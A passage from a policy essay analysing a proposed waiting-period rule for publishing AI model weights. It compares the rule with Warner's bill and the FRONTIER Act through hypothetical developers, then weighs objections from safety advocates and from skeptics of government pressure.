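**A large company with a model that is strong at hacking.** The company submits its weights on March 1. On March 4, vetted defenders get a hosted version that doesn't refuse requests. On March 21, the office writes that the model can break into a widely used firewall, whose maker promises a patch by April 8. The office extends the window once. On April 14, the company may publish the weights whether or not the patch is ready, though many hospitals won't have installed it by then.

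At the current pace of releases, waiting 44 days is expensive for the company. Under Warner's bill, it could have published on March 22. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could have published on March 1 unless the Commerce Secretary issued an emergency order.

A university group with a small model runs the practice test, scores far below the threshold and publishes the same day without filing anything. If the group is unsure, it can ask the office, and the model is exempt if the office doesn't answer within five working days. But even a group with a small budget would have to wait like anyone else if it trained a large open model further on attack code and the resulting model crossed the threshold.

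The FRONTIER Act also wouldn't cover this group, because its threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Rep. Obernolte's office says that tying coverage to research spending lets smaller innovators avoid unnecessary red tape. Warner's bill is riskier for the university because it covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at seriously dangerous tasks, and its testing provisions don't exempt small or academic developers. If the group misjudged a specialized biology model and couldn't cure the violation, ten days of fines would total at least $1 million.

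If a developer submits its model on May 3 and the reviewers never reply, it may publish on June 2, the end date on the automatic receipt it got when it submitted. A bank or a hosting site can use the receipt to confirm that the wait is over without asking an official. If somebody from the government phones on June 1 to ask for another week, the office has to log the call, and the request has no legal effect. The developer may still agree to wait, but it then has to report the delay for the public statistics.

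### Too weak for some, too trusting for others

Many safety advocates would find this rule too weak. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, argued that transparency will keep falling short without binding federal standards. The specimen rule requires a developer only to wait, not to achieve any particular result. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that even OpenAI wants more, in the form of mandatory "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. These tests are useful only if they can block deployment, so somebody would have to hold a veto.

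How much this objection matters depends on the danger. With hacking, defenders can make some repairs in 30 or 44 days, and those repairs remain even if the developer publishes against advice. With biological weapons there may be nothing to repair, and the rule would do little more than put a warning on record. People who expect a model that dangerous soon have a serious case for a veto. They should argue openly for licensing, with a judge and a time limit, rather than expect a consultation to block publication.

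Skeptics of government make the opposite complaint, that officials will apply pressure whatever the statute says. Officials would still control contracts, chip exports and investigations, and a ban on retaliation would be hard to enforce when an agency simply never offers a contract. A mandatory window could make matters worse for American developers of open-weight models, because the reported framework leaves them out, while the specimen rule would give officials their release dates and their models.

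The safeguards only partly answer that complaint. They can't stop an official from phoning a developer, but they would give the developer a better chance in court if it refused the official's request, and Congress would be able to see if finished models kept missing their dates. The statistics would still not include the delay if an official persuaded a developer to put off submitting its model, because the clock would not have started.
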